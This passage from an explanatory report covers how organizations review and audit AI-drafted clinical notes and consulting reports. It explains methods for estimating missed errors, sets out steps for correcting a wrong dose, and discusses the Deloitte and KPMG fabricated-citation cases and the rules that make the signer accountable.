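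However, searchers got no better at finding a type of target that the researchers never planted. If a hospital plants only wrong doses, its reviewers may get better at checking doses but no better at noticing missing caveats. The researchers also planted targets in a quarter of the screens, a far higher share than a busy clinic could manage. Searching a screen for letters of the alphabet is very different from reading a discharge letter, so the benefit for document review is uncertain.

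### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers who check the same documents separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark and release some fish, then count how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer has found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, the 10 they found imply a total of 20:

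estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain.

The estimate assumes that an error the first reviewer found is no easier for the second reviewer to find than any other error. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose the documents contain another 10 errors that can be found only by checking the notes to the accounts, and both reviewers relied on the company's summary tables instead. The reviewers would still find 12 and 10 errors, with 6 in common, so the estimate would still be 20. The true total would be 30, with 14 errors left instead of 4.

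The estimate is therefore usually closer to a minimum. Pairing reviewers with different training also helps, but both should look for every kind of error. If one checks only figures and the other checks only omissions, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high.

The result is unstable when the counts are small. With 5 errors in common instead of 6, the estimated total rises to 24 and the estimated number remaining rises to 7. With 7 in common, the estimated number remaining falls to about 2.

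Someone also has to remove false alarms and decide when two descriptions refer to the same error, which is difficult. The 618 findings in the audit by Fox and colleagues represented about 265 distinct errors under one method of grouping and between 352 and 529 under another.

### When a sample contains no errors

Outputs can contain errors even when an audit finds none. If a share *p* of all outputs contains an error, the chance that a random sample of 300 has no errors is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. Finding no errors in the sample is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of up to about 1%, or about 100 of 10,000 outputs.

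Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. After *n* outputs with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The 5% limit given earlier for serious discrepancies in the paediatric trial also comes from this rule. An organization would need 3,000 outputs without an error to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

The rule assumes that the auditors notice every error in the sample. If they miss a third of errors, the limit for 300 outputs rises from 1% to about 1.5%. The limit also applies only to the kind of output sampled, so 300 clean letters about sprained ankles are weak evidence about letters for patients on blood thinners.

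### What to do after finding an error

An error that gets past review can spread. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that later notes, referrals, orders, billing codes and other AI tools may all reuse a signed note. If it contains a wrong dose, the next medication list may repeat it. Correcting the original note is therefore only part of the work. For the enoxaparin note with the wrong weight, the steps would be:

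1. **Stop use.** Put the order on hold and find out which doses the patient has already received.
2. **Trace copies and decisions.** Look for 86 kg and 86 mg in later notes, referral letters, pharmacy records and AI summaries, and find any other dose that someone calculated from the weight.
3. **Correct.** Issue a new version that states what changed, and mark the old one as replaced. Keep the old one, because investigators may need to see what people relied on.
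4. **Notify.** Tell the patient and everyone who acted on the wrong figure. Tell the software supplier too, as well as any regulator that requires a report.
5. **Search for the same fault.** Compare the weight in other AI-drafted notes with the weight in the chart, starting with notes from the same software version or template.

The last step is easy to skip once the patient is safe, but software can repeat a fault in every document of the same kind. If the search finds more cases, the organization should stop using the tool for that task until someone finds the cause.

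### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind its compliance rules for people on welfare. Letters the department (2025) released under freedom of information law show what went wrong with Deloitte's report.

The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist. It gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and made errors in its summary of a Federal Court case. According to Fortune (2025), it also contained a fabricated quote from a court judgment.

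The department learned of the problem on 22 August, when a journalist passed on the concerns of a welfare academic. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, told reporters that he had alerted the media. The complaint came from simply looking up the citations, and Crawford confirmed that the two works did not exist. Neither Deloitte's review nor the department's had caught the false citations.

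Deloitte said it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarize the court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. These jobs sound clerical, which may be why nobody checked the results closely. The department said Deloitte staff apologized for "poorly transcribed" citations but did not tell it that AI was the cause.

The department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte's chief risk officer also directed a review of the whole report, and the firm sent corrected versions on 26 September.

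Deloitte said the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but correcting a footnote doesn't establish it. According to the journalist's letter, the Carney article argued against a kind of welfare condition, but the report cited it to support a point about the design of computer systems. Correcting the article's title does not make it support that point. Whoever corrects such a report has to check whether each conclusion is still supported without the faulty source.

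### KPMG's report on AI

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, found problems in the report with an automated search and then checked it by hand. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that only 5 of the 45 citations accurately matched a real source. Of the rest, 28 had a changed title or an invented part, and 12 were too vague to trace.

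GPTZero also compared 33 of the sources it could identify with the claims they were meant to support. It labelled 12 as supporting the claim, 7 as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it. Even among the five accurate citations, only one fully supported its claim. A reviewer who checked only that the sources existed would have missed most of the problem. One case study included the claim that a Japanese railway used AI agents, but the source was a 2019 press release that did not mention AI.

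GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the Financial Times verified its findings, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* reports that UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what the KPMG report said about them, and that KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) cautions that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used or how extensively.

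The report had been public for about eight months when GPTZero published its findings in June 2026. By then, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated the report's claims, and chatbots were citing it. Withdrawing a report does not remove claims already repeated elsewhere, so the publisher has to contact the outlets that used it.

One of the repeated claims was that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's own survey of chief executives from the same month gave 71% for what looks like the same question. GPTZero acknowledges that there may be an innocent explanation. Still, 55% is plausible enough to pass a casual check, and anyone at KPMG who compared the two reports could have asked about the difference.

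### Documented cases with a wrong dose

Public cases of harm from an AI-written dose or financial figure are harder to find, probably because anyone can look up a citation but only people with access to the patient's chart can check a dose. The best-documented examples come from studies that looked for errors.

In the UC Davis pilot, physicians found errors with a risk of serious harm in 19 of the 356 drafts they rated (5.3%). One draft's treatment plan had the wrong dose of a drug, and another draft wrongly said that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. These are examples of errors a review has to catch rather than errors that got through, because the physicians found them.

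*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested an AI scribe on simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, or about 2%. For example, it recorded a 145 mg product as 160 mg, and a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. Both entries look normal, and the researchers found them by comparing the scribe's records with ones a person had made.

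### Who answers for a signed output

The person or firm that signs a document is usually responsible for it. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account by cardiologists who use an AI scribe, says that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed". This is the cardiologists' opinion, but it matches the general professional rule. The UK's General Medical Council, for example, requires doctors to keep clear and accurate records.

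In US finance, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading. The certification therefore covers selective emphasis as well as wrong numbers, and it is still required when an AI system wrote the first draft.

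The organization can also be held responsible for errors. In the Australian case, the department demanded its money back from Deloitte, not from the employee who formatted the citations.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gives a reviewer 20 seconds per letter would have trouble showing that it provides the necessary support.

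These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and the later one is for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. A tool that only drafts letters or summarizes company filings may not count as high-risk.

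Under US law, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so do not have to rely mainly on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this test in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. For example, software that recommends 86 mg of enoxaparin gives a clinician something to review if it also shows the weight, the date of the measurement and the dosing rule, but not if it shows only the dose.

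The FDA's test depends on whether clinicians can review the advice, even if they don't. It determines how the agency regulates the software but doesn't determine who pays if a patient is harmed.

Many drafting tools fall outside these rules. Toro-Tobon notes that radiology AI is regulated as medical device software, while the generative AI used in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) write in *AI Scribes* that scribes have "largely sidestepped regulatory requirements" and that their safety remains an open question. For these tools, the signer's professional duty and the organization's own audits may be the main protection.

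Audit records also help settle who was at fault. If a hospital learns from planted errors that its reviewers miss half of the wrong doses but changes nothing, it can't reasonably blame the next miss on the clinician who signed.
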